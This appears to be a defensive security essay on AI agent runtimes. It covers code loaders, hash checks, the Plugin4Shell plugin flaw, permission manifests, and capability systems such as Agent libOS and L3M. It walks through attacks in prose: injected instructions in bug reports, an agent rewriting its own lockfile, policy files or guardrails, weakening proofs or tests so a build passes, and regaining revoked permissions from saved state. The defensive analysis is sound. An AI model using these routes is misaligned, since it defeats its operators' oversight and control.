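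The loader has to control only the routes whose code runs with the runtime's authority. The bug-report agent may need a new library to run the project's tests, and that library can't harm the runtime if it stays in the sandbox where the tests run. A small change can add a route to the group the loader must control, such as having the agent install test packages into the Python environment that the harness uses.

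### A loader that the model component cannot call

For code that will run with the runtime's authority, a safe loading sequence has six steps.

1. The host, meaning the part of the runtime that a person configures, selects the code. The model component has no message that can name something to load.
2. The host fetches the files into a directory that neither the agent nor the commands it runs can write to.
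3. The loader computes a hash of the fetched bytes.
4. The loader compares this hash with a list of approved hashes and stops if it finds no match.
5. The loader starts the code from that same directory, with only the permissions that this code needs.
6. The loader shuts down, and no more code can enter until someone restarts the runtime.

In symbols, the loader starts a set of files *b* only if

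*H*(*b*) ∈ *A*,

where *H* is the hash function and *A* is the approved list. The check also requires that the model component have no path to an operation that changes *A*. Otherwise an attacker could add a malicious plugin's hash and then pass the test.

A proposal on samy-blog meets the first condition but not the second. It describes a lockfile format named Seal, separate from the WebAssembly runtime of that name. After someone reviews a plugin, the lockfile records the SHA-256 hash of every file in the plugin. Before loading the plugin, the agent hashes the files again and flags or blocks any change, including an added or missing file. Covering the whole set of files is sensible because a program may load a file that no reviewed file mentions.

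However, the lockfile is in the project's repository so that the team can review changes to it, and the bug-report agent can edit that repository. If the agent could also write to the plugin's files, it could change the plugin and its recorded hash together, and the hash check would pass before any reviewer saw the edit. The loader should instead read the lockfile from a place the agent cannot write to, such as a separate copy of the last version that a person merged.

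Closing the loader before the model runs delays security fixes. A plugin with a known security hole keeps running until someone approves a new hash and restarts the runtime, a delay that automatic updates are meant to avoid. A nightly restart with newly approved hashes would limit the delay and still keep the loader closed while the model runs.

### Runtime Modules in Agent libOS

Zhang built Agent libOS for agents that acquire tools, skills and helper processes after deployment, but they do not acquire Runtime Modules this way. The host selects these modules, which are ordinary Python code, and the runtime loads them before `Runtime.open()` returns. Zhang describes them as hash-trusted. A module can register tools, internal system calls, connections to outside services and start-up hooks. Interactive terminal support, for example, comes as an optional module.

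The runtime constructs its managers, loads the modules, installs the handlers for interrupted work, and then finishes recovering from any earlier crash. Modules load before recovery because recovery may need code that only a module supplies. If an operation's rules require a recovery handler and no module has installed one, the runtime will not start. The runtime runs the trusted start-up hooks before it marks itself as open.

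Loading a module does not by itself give any agent a new permission. If the maintainer of the bug-report agent adds the terminal module, the agent's process cannot use the terminal tool until the host grants that process a capability for it. In OpenClaw, by contrast, a new plugin gets all of the main process's authority.

The capability rule restricts agents that call a module, but not the module itself. A Runtime Module is trusted Python inside the runtime, so Zhang counts it as part of the trusted computing base. Agent libOS therefore covers the early steps and the closing of the loader, but it doesn't start modules with limited permissions. A malicious module approved by mistake could presumably read whatever the runtime can read.

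Local tool servers are a separate gap because, as Zhang states, they run as native code under the host's account and the protocol does not confine them. The model cannot add a server, since the host registers each one and supplies the command that starts it. The runtime also checks just before each call that the server's registered specification hasn't changed, but this doesn't prove that the program behind it is unchanged, so a careful host would hash the server's files too.

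Agents in this system can save images, which are templates for new processes, and an image can list the start-up modules it requires. If a listed module is missing, a runtime that copies this idea should refuse to use the image and never load the module in response. Otherwise, an agent could get a module loaded by listing it in an image.

### Operating-system limits on loading code

A loader controls only the code that passes through it. A process can bypass it by starting another program, reading a library from disk, or writing machine instructions into its own memory. The operating system can block each of these.

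On Linux, a process can filter its own system calls using a kernel feature called seccomp. The process cannot remove the filter later, and its child processes inherit it. Right after loading its plugins, a host can install a filter that blocks the calls that start programs. The kernel then prevents the process from starting any, even if an attacker takes it over.

Another rule forbids memory that is both writable and executable, and forbids making memory executable after it has been written. An attacker who exploits a bug often begins by placing machine instructions in memory as data, and this rule keeps the processor from running them. The rule conflicts with just-in-time compilers, which speed up languages such as JavaScript by writing machine code while a program runs. A runtime that relies on such a compiler has to turn the compiler off or do without the rule.

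The third measure is to forbid execution from any directory the process can write to. Linux does not start programs or load compiled libraries from a file system mounted with the `noexec` option, but the agent can still save files there.

Together these measures leave a compiled program with few ways to acquire new machine code. They are much weaker when the process is an interpreter or can start one. When someone runs `python cleanup.py`, the kernel starts Python, which is in an approved system directory. Python then reads the script as a file, so `noexec` on the script's directory doesn't stop it. A runtime written in Python doesn't even need to start a program. It can import a new module or execute a string of text without creating any executable memory, so it can load a plugin through an ordinary file read while all three restrictions are active.

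Designers can recover some of the protection by making every directory on the interpreter's search path read-only. Since version 6.14, Linux has also let an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a given script to run as a program. This works only if the interpreter makes the check, which covers files but not code that a program assembles in memory. Agent libOS rejects all import statements in code that the model writes.

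The restrictions also can't apply to every part of an agent. The bug-report agent's executor has to start compilers and test programs, so a ban on starting new programs would make it useless, and the commands it runs need a sandbox instead. Parallax applies such a ban to the process that calls the model, and a process that holds keys is another good candidate.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked download

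*Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, describes a failure in comparing fetched code with approved code. The flaw affected the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

Some plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a commit, a saved version of a Git repository identified by a hash. Someone reviews that version, and every agent is then supposed to run it. According to AIR, the agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never verified that the files they obtained came from it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different files while the pin still appeared intact. Those files then ran with the access of the person using the agent.

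Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR's explanation that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and that each update repeats the unchecked step. A plugin installed months earlier could therefore change without the user doing anything.

Help Net Security reported that by 18 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had retired Gemini CLI and did not plan to fix it. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its hosting service already blocks the misleading names that one variant uses. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

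AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product, and says in its disclosure that customers using them were not affected, so the two vendors' fixes are better evidence for the flaw than AIR's account. AIR's description of normal practice also differs from that of Red Hat, which a month earlier had described plugin updates as having no version pin or content hash. Red Hat and AIR may be describing different ways of distributing plugins, but neither method guaranteed that the user's machine would run a reviewed version.

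A loader should check the files it received rather than the request it made. The program that will run the code should do this immediately before running it. AIR also supports checking at that point, saying that no marketplace can fully fix the flaw because each agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. If the program hashes the files directly, it no longer matters how Git or any other download tool interprets a name.

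Separating the model from the loader would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to influence the model. A runtime needs both protections because they cover different attackers.

Even a correct comparison proves only that the code matches what someone approved. AIR reports that in an earlier experiment it published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Approval can also rest on the wrong evidence. After disabling 15 compromised plugins in June 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reminded users that its verified vendor badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. A real company can still publish harmful code or lose control of its account.

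### Permission manifests for tool servers

Reviewers make mistakes, so even approved code should start with few permissions. AgentBound, the system by Bühler and colleagues, follows Android, where each app declares the resources it needs. Every MCP server gets a manifest of the resources it needs, such as particular files, network addresses or secrets. An enforcement engine then runs the server and blocks access to anything outside the manifest. The server needs no changes.

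A manifest for the false Google Maps server would allow connections only to Google's mapping address. The server could still assemble the attacker's address, but the connection would fail. The manifest also helps against a server that turns malicious later. A hash check at start-up misses this case if the reviewed code already contained the delayed change, but the engine applies the same limits on every call.

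The main practical difficulty is writing the manifests. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests automatically from the source code of the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes and said that the manifest format could express every permission their servers needed. The engine added 0.6 milliseconds on average and blocked most of the attacks in several malicious servers.

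Automatic generation is riskier when the server's author is the attacker. A generator that reads source code describes what the code does, so it could list a malicious connection as a requirement. The Google Maps server disguises the address of its malicious connection, so the generator might miss it and the connection would stay blocked. But an attacker could state the address openly and hope nobody questions it, so a person still has to check why a mapping tool needs a second address.

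Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a manifest doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions it grants. They also exclude attacks that mislead the model without touching any system resource.

### WebAssembly plugins and who may grant permissions

Wassette is Microsoft's runtime for tools packaged as WebAssembly components. A component starts with no access, whereas AgentBound restricts programs that would otherwise have broad access. Each component has its own policy for files, network hosts and environment variables. In Microsoft's example, a grammar plugin cannot send off a server's SSH keys because nobody has granted it access to them. Developers have to port existing tools to WebAssembly, which Microsoft calls the biggest barrier to adoption.

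A component's instructions are separate from its writable memory, so it can't turn data into new WebAssembly code by itself. A component could contain an interpreter and run a script, but that script would have only the component's permissions. This avoids much of the difficulty that interpreters cause for ordinary processes.

Wassette confines tools well in theory, but it lets the model load them. Microsoft's *Built-in Tools* lists the tools available when the server starts. One loads a component from a registry or a local file. Others grant a component access to storage, a network host or an environment variable. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* recommends granting permissions by asking the AI agent in ordinary language, and the agent then calls the right tool.

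The model component can reach both the loader and the permission settings. An attacker who controlled the bug-report agent's output could request a malicious component, then grant it access to a network host and to the variable that holds the pull-request token. The sandbox would allow this access while working as designed, because the attacker would have written the policy it enforces.

In Microsoft's demonstration, GitHub Copilot asks the user to confirm before it loads a component and before it grants network access. The user can block either action, but this makes both Copilot's prompt and the user's attention part of the trusted computing base. The protection disappears if another client approves tool calls automatically. The user also approves a location rather than specific bytes, because the demonstration loads a component under the tag `latest`, which its publisher can move to a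 new version at any time. Such registries also accept content hashes, which would tie the approval to one version.

Microsoft deliberately leaves Wassette's loader open so that agents can find and load missing tools by themselves. An operator who wants the stricter design could load the components and set their policies before a session, then block the model's access to the loading and granting tools. The operator would also have to restrict the agent's shell, because Wassette can grant permissions through a command-line program and stores them in policy files.

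### Certificates tied to the installed tools

A loader controls what may start, but outside services usually cannot tell whether an agent has changed since they gave it access. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that stop working when the agent's tools change. The paper uses "capability" to mean the agent's model and tools, not an unforgeable reference.

Each certificate contains a hash of the agent's skills manifest. The manifest lists every tool with its identifier, version, code hash and permissions. Before granting access to a credential, a verifier hashes the current manifest and compares the results:

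*H*(current manifest) = *H*(certified manifest).

If an agent's current tools differ from those its certificate covers, the verifier refuses access until a person or organization authorizes the new set. It also checks the chain of signatures behind the certificate, the agent's trust level, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. The basic version of this verification takes about 97 microseconds. A version that lets an agent prove facts about its tools without disclosing the whole list takes 13.8 milliseconds.

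Suppose an organization certifies the bug-report agent with tools for editing code and running tests, and someone later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The addition changes the manifest hash, so the agent loses access under Zhou's certificate, whereas an ordinary certificate would let access continue because the agent's identity is unchanged. Changes to the conversation or the agent's memories do not affect the hash, so Zhou's certificate remains valid during normal use.

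The protection depends on what the hashes in the manifest cover. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools, but only a public description (name, version and interface) of closed-source tools. A vendor, or an attacker who had taken over the vendor's systems, could therefore replace a closed-source program without changing the certificate's hash, as long as the description stayed the same.

The comparison also needs an accurate list of current tools, but an attacker who controls the runtime could submit the old list to the verification procedure. A loader outside the model's reach is a better source because it has just hashed the files it started. The certificate then extends the loader's check to services on other machines.

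### Skillware: reviewed code in a shared process

Skillware packages tools as bundles of reviewed Python code, typed inputs, tests and written guidance for the model. Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, bases this design on separating "cognition" from "capability". The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments instead of writing code for the task, and the bundle determines how the work is done.

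Skillware separates choosing an operation from writing its code, so an attacker who writes the model's output can only choose among existing operations and supply data to them. This is much less than a general shell allows. But the bundles and the adapters that connect them to the model run inside one Python process, so no process boundary separates the operations' code from the rest of the runtime.

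The difference matters when a bundle is malicious or has an exploitable bug. Code in a shared Python process can generally read the process's environment variables, inspect other objects and replace functions in other modules. Peilivanidis presents a credential interface meant to keep secrets out of environment variables, but the published base class falls back to them when it finds a secret nowhere else. A bundle that searches email could then read a key meant for a bundle that signs payments.

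Skillware's confirmation gates have a similar weakness. For irreversible actions, a bundle runs only if its arguments include `confirmed: true`. This catches a model that skips confirmation by mistake, but an attacker who controls the model's output can include the flag. The gate protects against that attacker only if the host removes any `confirmed` value the model supplies and sets the flag itself after a person agrees.

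To save memory and prompt space, Skillware can also search its registry while the agent works and import a bundle's code when the model first calls it. It looks in the project's own `skills` directory before the shared and built-in collections. According to Peilivanidis, it halts if a bundle in one location hides a bundle of the same name in another. This check does not catch a bundle with a new name, and the bug-report agent edits files in the project directory. A safer configuration would ignore the project directory, hash every bundle, and import them all before the first model call.

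Peilivanidis prefers a single process partly for speed, putting the delay of a separate MCP server at 8 to 15 milliseconds. That delay matters for a robot's control loop but hardly at all for most agents. In one of the paper's email tasks, the agent took 11.7 seconds over an average of 3.7 turns, so adding 15 milliseconds to each turn would lengthen the task by about half a percent. A developer can wrap a Skillware bundle in an MCP server with little extra code, so the bundle could run in a separate process under an AgentBound manifest and keep its typed inputs and tests.

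### Skills that contain only text

A skill may be a single page of instructions, with no program to start and no library to import, so a ban on executable memory doesn't affect it. It can still change what the agent does, because the model reads it alongside the user's request.

Text can also bring in code by influencing which libraries the agent chooses. *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) examines marketplace skills for Claude Code that do this. A skill might recommend a particular package for reading settings files. When the bug-report agent next repairs the settings parser, it installs that package, and the package's code runs. A scan of the skill would find no code, so the check has to happen at installation, for example by letting the sandbox download packages only from a list that the maintainer has approved.

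Tool descriptions can have the same effect, since the model also reads them. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool whose description changes after the third call to one that contains an instruction to look for access keys in a configuration file. The server's code can stay the same throughout. Agent libOS fixes each MCP tool's schema before calls. A host could also fix the full description and reject any later change.

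Hashing a written skill is still worthwhile, because it ensures that the model receives the version someone reviewed. Written skills are harder to review than code, however. A reviewer can run a program in a sandbox and see which files it opens, but the effect of a paragraph depends on the model, the task and the other text in the conversation. A designer who uses Zhou's certificates must also decide whether written skills belong in the manifest. If they are treated as ordinary context, adding a new one does not invalidate the certificate.

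Agent libOS handles this uncertainty by giving skills no authority of their own. An agent needs permission to activate a skill, and activation can make more tools visible to the model, but Zhang requires every later operation to pass the same permission checks as before. A malicious skill can therefore misuse only what the agent was already allowed to do. The bug-report agent could still write a patch that disables certificate checking because the skill recommends it for "compatibility", and neither the hash checks nor the permission checks would stop it.

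## Letting an agent add tools without adding authority

A closed loader keeps unreviewed code out of the runtime, but an agent also writes code as part of its work. The bug-report agent may write a script to reproduce a crash, then save it as a tool after several similar reports. A ban on all new code would prevent both and make a coding agent much less useful.

### The case for harnesses that change themselves

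Some researchers want agents to go further and revise their own harnesses. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *HARNESS²* that an agent's results depend on its harness as well as its model, and that a harness fixed in advance often works poorly on new kinds of tasks. Their system changes the harness but leaves the model's weights alone. It runs a task once, proposes two sets of harness edits and tries each set on the same task. It then combines the edits that seem to help and runs the task again.

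One such round raised scores in all four pairings of model and harness that Xu and colleagues tested, by up to 11.5 points on a benchmark of office-style work and 11.8 percentage points on one of legal work. It also took four runs of the task instead of one. By default a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the edits, so the main results are better evidence that editing harnesses helps than that agents can improve themselves. They also report gains when the same model did the task and wrote the edits.

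The system can edit eight parts of the harness: the system prompt, guardrails, memory, skills, tool guidance, scripts, subagents and a middleware plugin. A separated runtime could let an agent edit most of these, since they are either text or scripts that can run in a sandbox. Edits to the plugin are harder to allow if it runs inside the harness's process. Edits to the guardrails are also harder to allow, because the agent could remove them.

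Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, object to restarting an agent every time one of its components changes. They expect future harnesses to write and install changes to their own components while still serving requests. Each restart would lose the agent's working state and interrupt its tasks, and a faulty change can disable the process needed for recovery. Their framework, Cordis, replaces components in a running program and keeps a way to undo each component's changes. Undoing changes helps when a component malfunctions, but it can't recall a key that a malicious component has already sent to an outsider.

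The reachability requirement does permit new tools, under one condition. Suppose the agent adds a tool *t*, and every arrow out of *t* leads to something that the model component could already reach. Any path through *t* then ends somewhere that was already in *R*(*m*), so the new reachable set is

*R*′(*m*) = *R*(*m*) ∪ {*t*}.

A new tool that runs with no more authority than the agent already had only gives the agent a quicker way to do what it could already do. If the agent couldn't load code, manage the runtime or read keys before, it still can't. This doesn't hold for code that runs with more authority than the agent had, such as a plugin in the harness's process.

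### Agent libOS: visible tools and permitted operations

Agent libOS tries to meet this condition by keeping two lists for each agent process. One contains the tools that the model can see and request. The other contains the process's capabilities, which the runtime keeps on its behalf, much as Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor did. Activating a skill, registering a tool, starting a child process or restoring a saved state can lengthen the list of tools. Zhang requires that none of these widen the process's authority over resources that already exist. Write *A* for the actions the model can see, *C* for the capabilities over existing resources, *M* for the limits of the current task, and Δ⁺ for an expansion. Then

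Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*C*  and  Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*M*.

The formula's "does not imply" is too weak if read strictly, because a single harmless expansion would satisfy it. Designers need the stronger rule in the surrounding text, that no change an agent makes to its own tools may widen its authority over existing resources. The host can still grant more authority on purpose, and a process receives a handle to any new object it creates in the runtime's memory.

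When process *p* makes request *r*, the runtime should carry it out only if six things are true at once:

OpAdmit(*p*, *r*) = live(*p*) ∧ cap(*C*, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*M*, *r*) ∧ policyOrHuman(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ primitive(*r*).

| Term | What must be true | When the bug-report agent edits the settings parser |
|---|---|---|
| live | The requesting process is active | The agent's session has not ended |
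| cap | The process holds a capability for this operation on this resource | It may write files in the source tree |
| ceiling | The limits of the current task allow the effect | A bug-fixing task may change source files |
| policyOrHuman | A fixed rule allows the request, or a person approves it | A rule allows edits to source files without asking |
| budget | Enough of the process's allowance remains | It has not reached its limit on bytes written |
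| primitive | The request uses an operation that the runtime defines, with typed arguments | "Write file", with a path and the new contents |

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. A person's approval doesn't replace a missing capability, and an unspent budget doesn't authorize anything. The log can show that the runtime allowed a request earlier, but a process can't use that entry as permission to repeat the request.

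A capability can allow an operation, deny it, or require the runtime to ask a person. It can expire or permit a limited number of uses. A denial overrides a permission, and a process that passes a capability to a child can narrow it but never widen it. The runtime counts each operation against the budgets of the process and all its ancestors, so an agent can't get a larger budget by splitting its work among children.

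The task ceiling is useful when capabilities outlast a task. A maintainer might give the agent a standing capability to edit three repositories, then limit a task's ceiling to one of them. But this protection depends on how carefully the operator writes the ceiling. In the current format, an empty list of permitted outside effects forbids all of them, while omitting the list imposes no limit. If the operator writes no ceiling, the runtime creates a record at launch that doesn't restrict what the host grants later.

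A request that sends data somewhere must also pass a separate check on information flow. The runtime labels data by sensitivity and source, and the host records the highest sensitivity each destination may receive. An agent that may push to a public repository therefore still can't push text labelled as secret. This addresses the earlier case in which an agent reads private notes and posts them in a pull request. For some destinations, a person can approve sending one exact piece of data once. When the runtime combines data, it deliberately errs on the side of caution and keeps the highest sensitivity, even if the model seems to have ignored the sensitive part, so one secret file can restrict a good deal of later work.

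### A model-written tool and a refused file write

Suppose the bug-report agent writes a TypeScript tool that reads a test log and lists the failing tests. An instruction hidden in a bug report makes the model add a line that writes a file to the runtime's plugin directory. Under Zhang's rules, the tool would go through the following steps.

1. The agent submits the source code for registration. The runtime doesn't accept imports of any kind, so the tool can't bring in a library that opens files by another route. The runtime stores the source with its hash and adds the tool to this one process's list. The process's capabilities stay the same.
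2. The model calls the tool. The runtime starts it in Deno, a program that runs TypeScript, under a supervisor that can stop it and any processes it starts.
3. The tool has one way to ask the runtime for anything, a function called `libos.syscall`. It uses this function to request the test log. The runtime checks the format of the message and passes it to the same file component that serves the built-in tools. The process has a capability to read the log, so the read succeeds.
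4. The added line uses the same function to request a write to `src/../../plugins/helper.py`. The file component first works out the real location, which is outside the source tree. It finds no capability for writing there and refuses. This happens before the runtime prepares any outside effect, so nothing reaches the disk.

The refusal doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the tool as malicious. The file system performs the check, so it applies equally to a tool that came with the runtime and one that the model wrote a minute ago. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, the individual tools performed the checks, so each new tool would need its own check.

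The design depends on Deno to confine the code. Zhang describes the supervisor and the ban on imports as additional defences, and does not claim to prove confinement or provide a kernel-grade sandbox. Code that escaped from Deno would run under the host's account and could write directly to the plugin directory. An operator could reduce this risk by running Deno under a kernel restriction such as Landlock. Tools the agent adds still have much less authority than Runtime Modules, which are trusted code inside the runtime.

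An agent that saves and restores its own state could regain authority in another way. Suppose it saves its state on Monday, while it has permission to publish packages, and the maintainer withdraws that permission on Tuesday. If a copy later started from Monday's state kept the old permission, the agent could undo the maintainer's decision. The runtime compares the saved capabilities with the current ones and drops any that the host has since revoked or that have expired. It also drops any with a limited number of uses.

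A crash raises a similar problem for single-use permissions. If the runtime fails just after sending a request to an outside service, it may have no record of whether the service acted on it. Agent libOS marks the result as unknown, counts the permission as used and does not send the request again automatically. This prevents a crash from causing a permitted payment to be made twice, but some legitimate work will stall until a person or a recovery routine establishes what happened.

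### L3M: permission as an argument

Agent libOS detects that a tool lacks permission when the tool makes its request. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a runtime from Amazon that can often detect this before the tool runs. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets a computer check mathematical proofs, and agents write their additions in the same language.

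When a session starts, the runtime reads the agent's grant, the record of what a person or a parent agent has allowed. It creates a token for each permission in the grant, such as access to a directory, a set of Git branches or a list of network hosts. Every function that touches files, processes, the network, Git or the model takes a matching token as an argument. For instance, the function that fetches a web page needs a network token, which contains the list of permitted hosts. Code that calls the function without a token doesn't compile, because a required argument is missing.

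These tokens closely resemble operating-system capabilities, so code must not be able to make its own. In Lean, only the module that defines a token type can construct one. A checker also examines every module during the build, after the compiler has expanded the code, so that an alias can't hide a call. It rejects any other module that constructs a token, and only a short list of trusted modules may contact the operating system directly.

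An agent adds a tool by saving a Lean file in its own directory, and the tool becomes available when the agent next starts. If the bug-report agent often searches the source tree for every call to a certain function, it can write the search once as a program, and the model then reads the result instead of each file. Eisenach and colleagues call such a program sealed because it must pass three checks.

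Before compiling the program, the runtime checks that it is a single expression without features that could run code during compilation. Rejecting the program later couldn't undo what that code had done. The compiler then checks the program's type, which lists the kinds of operation it uses, out of eleven. A search that declares only file reading can't contain a web request. Finally, the runtime offers the tool to the model only if the agent's tokens cover everything the program declares. If an attacker made the agent declare network access, the model still wouldn't receive the tool without a network token in the session.

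The declaration also lets a reviewer see what a program may access without reading the rest of it. Sealed programs can't call the model, start a shell or build software, but they can start other agents within the author's grant. Eisenach and colleagues give an example that uses this ability to sort bug reports. The main agent never reads the report. A sealed program gives it to a new agent with no project files or network access, asks whether it describes a fault in the parser, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Even if a malicious report takes control of that agent, it can pass on at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per question, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. Like the dual-LLM pattern, this approach works for sorting reports but not for fixing the fault.

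### What the L3M proofs cover

Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks in the code that runs. They proved that an accepted file path can't lead outside the agent's directories, and that the start-up code creates a token only for a permission in the grant. They also proved that when a parent agent creates a child, the child's grant never exceeds the parent's, and that a sealed program names only approved functions.

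The path proof covers only the text of the path, so separate code has to catch links that lead elsewhere. The proof about sealed programs covers only the functions they name directly, and the runtime trusts what those functions do in turn. No theorem shows that tokens can't be forged; that depends on the checks during the build. The security argument also relies on Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, Linux and outside programs such as Git. It doesn't cover an agent whose grant includes an unsandboxed shell.

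For an agent that writes its own tools, the most important gap is when the runtime loads them. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that a malicious Lean file is harmless during loading, and an attacker who controls the model's output can write such a file. A designer could narrow the gap by compiling the files in a separate restricted process.

Eisenach and colleagues tried to prove the simplest rule for a tree of agents, that no descendant's grant exceeds the root's, and found a counterexample one level down. A child also receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The version they proved adds those branches at each level, but it no longer applies once a person changes a grant partway down the tree.

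L3M can also let agents work on its source code, which again raises the problem of editable guardrails. A change that breaks a theorem's proof doesn't compile, but an agent could weaken the theorem's statement so that the build succeeds. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent making the improvements to control the specification and tests.

Tests of L3M give only weak support to the idea that tools an agent writes for itself make up for having fewer permissions. The tests used Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. Claude Code without permission checks solved 59.5% of the tasks at least once. L3M solved 41.7% with a shell, 27.0% without a shell but with the ability to load its own programs, and 24.3% with neither. Loading programs therefore added only one solved task, far fewer than were lost by removing the shell.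 The benefit may be larger in practice, because the prompts did not encourage agents to write programs and nobody had tuned the harness.

### Authority that arrives as the result of a call

A tool that only calls existing operations adds no authority, but the result of a call sometimes does. Suppose the maintainer lets the bug-report agent rent a small cloud machine to reproduce a fault that appears only on another operating system. The request is within the agent's permissions and budget. But the provider attaches a default account to the machine, and that account can read the company's stored files. The machine is now a new node in the graph, with arrows to files that the model component couldn't reach before.

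Checks on a purchase can't detect which powers the purchased resource gives an agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that two orders can have the same caller, price, terms and receipt and still return resources with different powers. A rule that examines only the order has to accept both or refuse both, even if only one is safe. Spending limits don't restrict free accounts, and an agent could open several under different names. A refund doesn't remove the agent's access if the provider leaves the credential working.

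Zhu and Wang therefore separate obtaining a resource from being able to use it. A broker outside the agent's control receives whatever the provider returns and quarantines it in a vault. A resolver then reads the provider's authenticated records to determine what the resource can do, regardless of what the agent ordered. If the records don't fully determine this, the resolver must assume the greatest power consistent with them or stop. In the example, it would find the default account and its access to the company's files.

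The broker activates the resource only if its permissions, combined with those the agent already has, stay within the task's limits. Checking each resource against its own list of allowed permissions isn't enough. A maintainer may let the agent read sensitive data or publish to the internet but not both, and two resources can each pass their own check while together breaking that rule.

After activation, the agent receives an opaque handle, a reference it can send back to the broker but can't turn into the underlying credential. To run a test on the rented machine, the agent sends the handle with a request, and the broker checks the request against the current limits before carrying it out. If the maintainer changes the policy, any handle the new policy doesn't allow stops working. Agent libOS can safely give a process a handle to a new object automatically because the object is in the runtime's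 own memory, but doing the same for a cloud account would be dangerous.

Zhu and Wang prove that an active resource can't exceed the agent's limits, but only if the broker handles every acquisition and use, and the provider's records are authentic and complete enough to judge. Their reference implementation accepted all 20 legitimate event sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones in a test set they defined themselves. It's less clear whether real services supply the necessary records. When they examined 32 units of material from five outside sources, no single one contained everything an activation decision needs. An operator would probably have to write and maintain a resolver for each provider. If a service only works by giving the agent the raw credential, and no gateway can control how that credential is used, the design doesn't allow the agent to use the service.

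### Scripts whose contents nobody checks

Most agents write ordinary Python or shell scripts, which have neither Lean's types nor a single entry point to the runtime. Since Parallax's Shield doesn't inspect a script's contents, a compromised agent can save harmful code as `repro.py` in one step and run it in the next. According to Fokou, Parallax's sensitivity labels can help if the script contains text from a secret file, but they don't catch harmful code that the model invents.

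Fokou proposes two remedies for future versions. Parallax could track which files the agent wrote and apply a stricter check whenever the agent tries to run them. However, the bug-report agent tests code it has just edited, so almost every test run would trigger the check, and a person who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them. Parallax could also analyse a script before running it. This would catch a script that openly names the signing key's file, but it could miss one that assembles the name from character codes, as the false Google Maps server did with its address. Better analysis would catch more of these tricks, but it could never catch them all.

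Sometimes a person can do the inspection instead. In L3M, a person who has read a Makefile can approve it with a command that agents cannot use. The runtime then stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it names for inclusion and the scripts it calls, in a place no agent session can change. Later runs go ahead only if those files are unchanged, and the model can't supply any arguments. This would stop the attack on Parallax in which the agent edits a Makefile and then calls `make`. It works much better for a build file that changes a few times a year than for a script that the agent rewrites ten times an hour.

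A sandbox such as Sandlock protects the signing key without anyone having to understand the script, because an attempt to read the key fails however well the code disguises it. Inspection can give similar assurance for L3M's sealed programs, because their language is restricted enough for the compiler to establish which operations a program can call without predicting what it will do. But an agent can't write a sealed program in Python, or use one to run a project's existing tests.

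Inspection can still catch misuse of what the sandbox permits, such as a vulnerability inserted into the source tree or private code hidden in a request to a package registry, though it will miss some cases. The safest order is to confine every script first, then focus inspection on the changes that leave the sandbox. That way, a script that passes inspection by mistake still can't reach the loader, the configuration or the keys.

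L3M's primitives also let a designer divide the permissions between two agents. The builder can write and compile code but can't run the result. The runner can execute the finished program but can't change it, has no network connection and can write only to a new output directory. If an instruction takes over the builder, the resulting program can't run until the parent agent hands it to the runner. Eisenach and colleagues add that compiling can itself run code, through build scripts and compiler plugins, so the builder needs a sandbox as well.

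## Keeping configuration and management interfaces out of the model's reach

A sandbox protects a runtime's configuration only if the configuration is outside the sandbox. Many coding agents keep some of their configuration in the project directory because developers like to share settings through the repository. If the bug-report agent is allowed to write to any file in the project, it can change the rules that are supposed to limit it.

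### What an attacker gains from each interface

A typical runtime's management interfaces include configuration files, as well as ports, sockets and calls that let someone change how it behaves.

| Interface | What it controls | What a write gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Which actions need a person's approval | Actions that nobody has to approve |
| Policy files | The rules that the checks apply | An exception for one harmful action, or a weaker sandbox |
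| Tool-server lists and hooks | Commands that the runtime starts at launch or after certain events | Code that runs with the user's authority |
| Local administration port | Whatever an operator can change while the runtime is running | The operator's powers |
| Container control socket | The service that starts and stops containers | A new container with access to the host's files |
| Restart and update calls | When the runtime rereads its files, and which version runs | Activation of files changed earlier, or a return to a version with a known flaw |
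| Logs and saved sessions | The record of what happened | Missing evidence, or a false history that a resumed session accepts |
| Memory and instruction files | Text that the model reads in later sessions | Instructions that outlast the current session |

Hooks and tool-server lists are especially dangerous because the commands in them often run outside the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. A malicious hook in a shared repository can also affect everyone who clones the repository.

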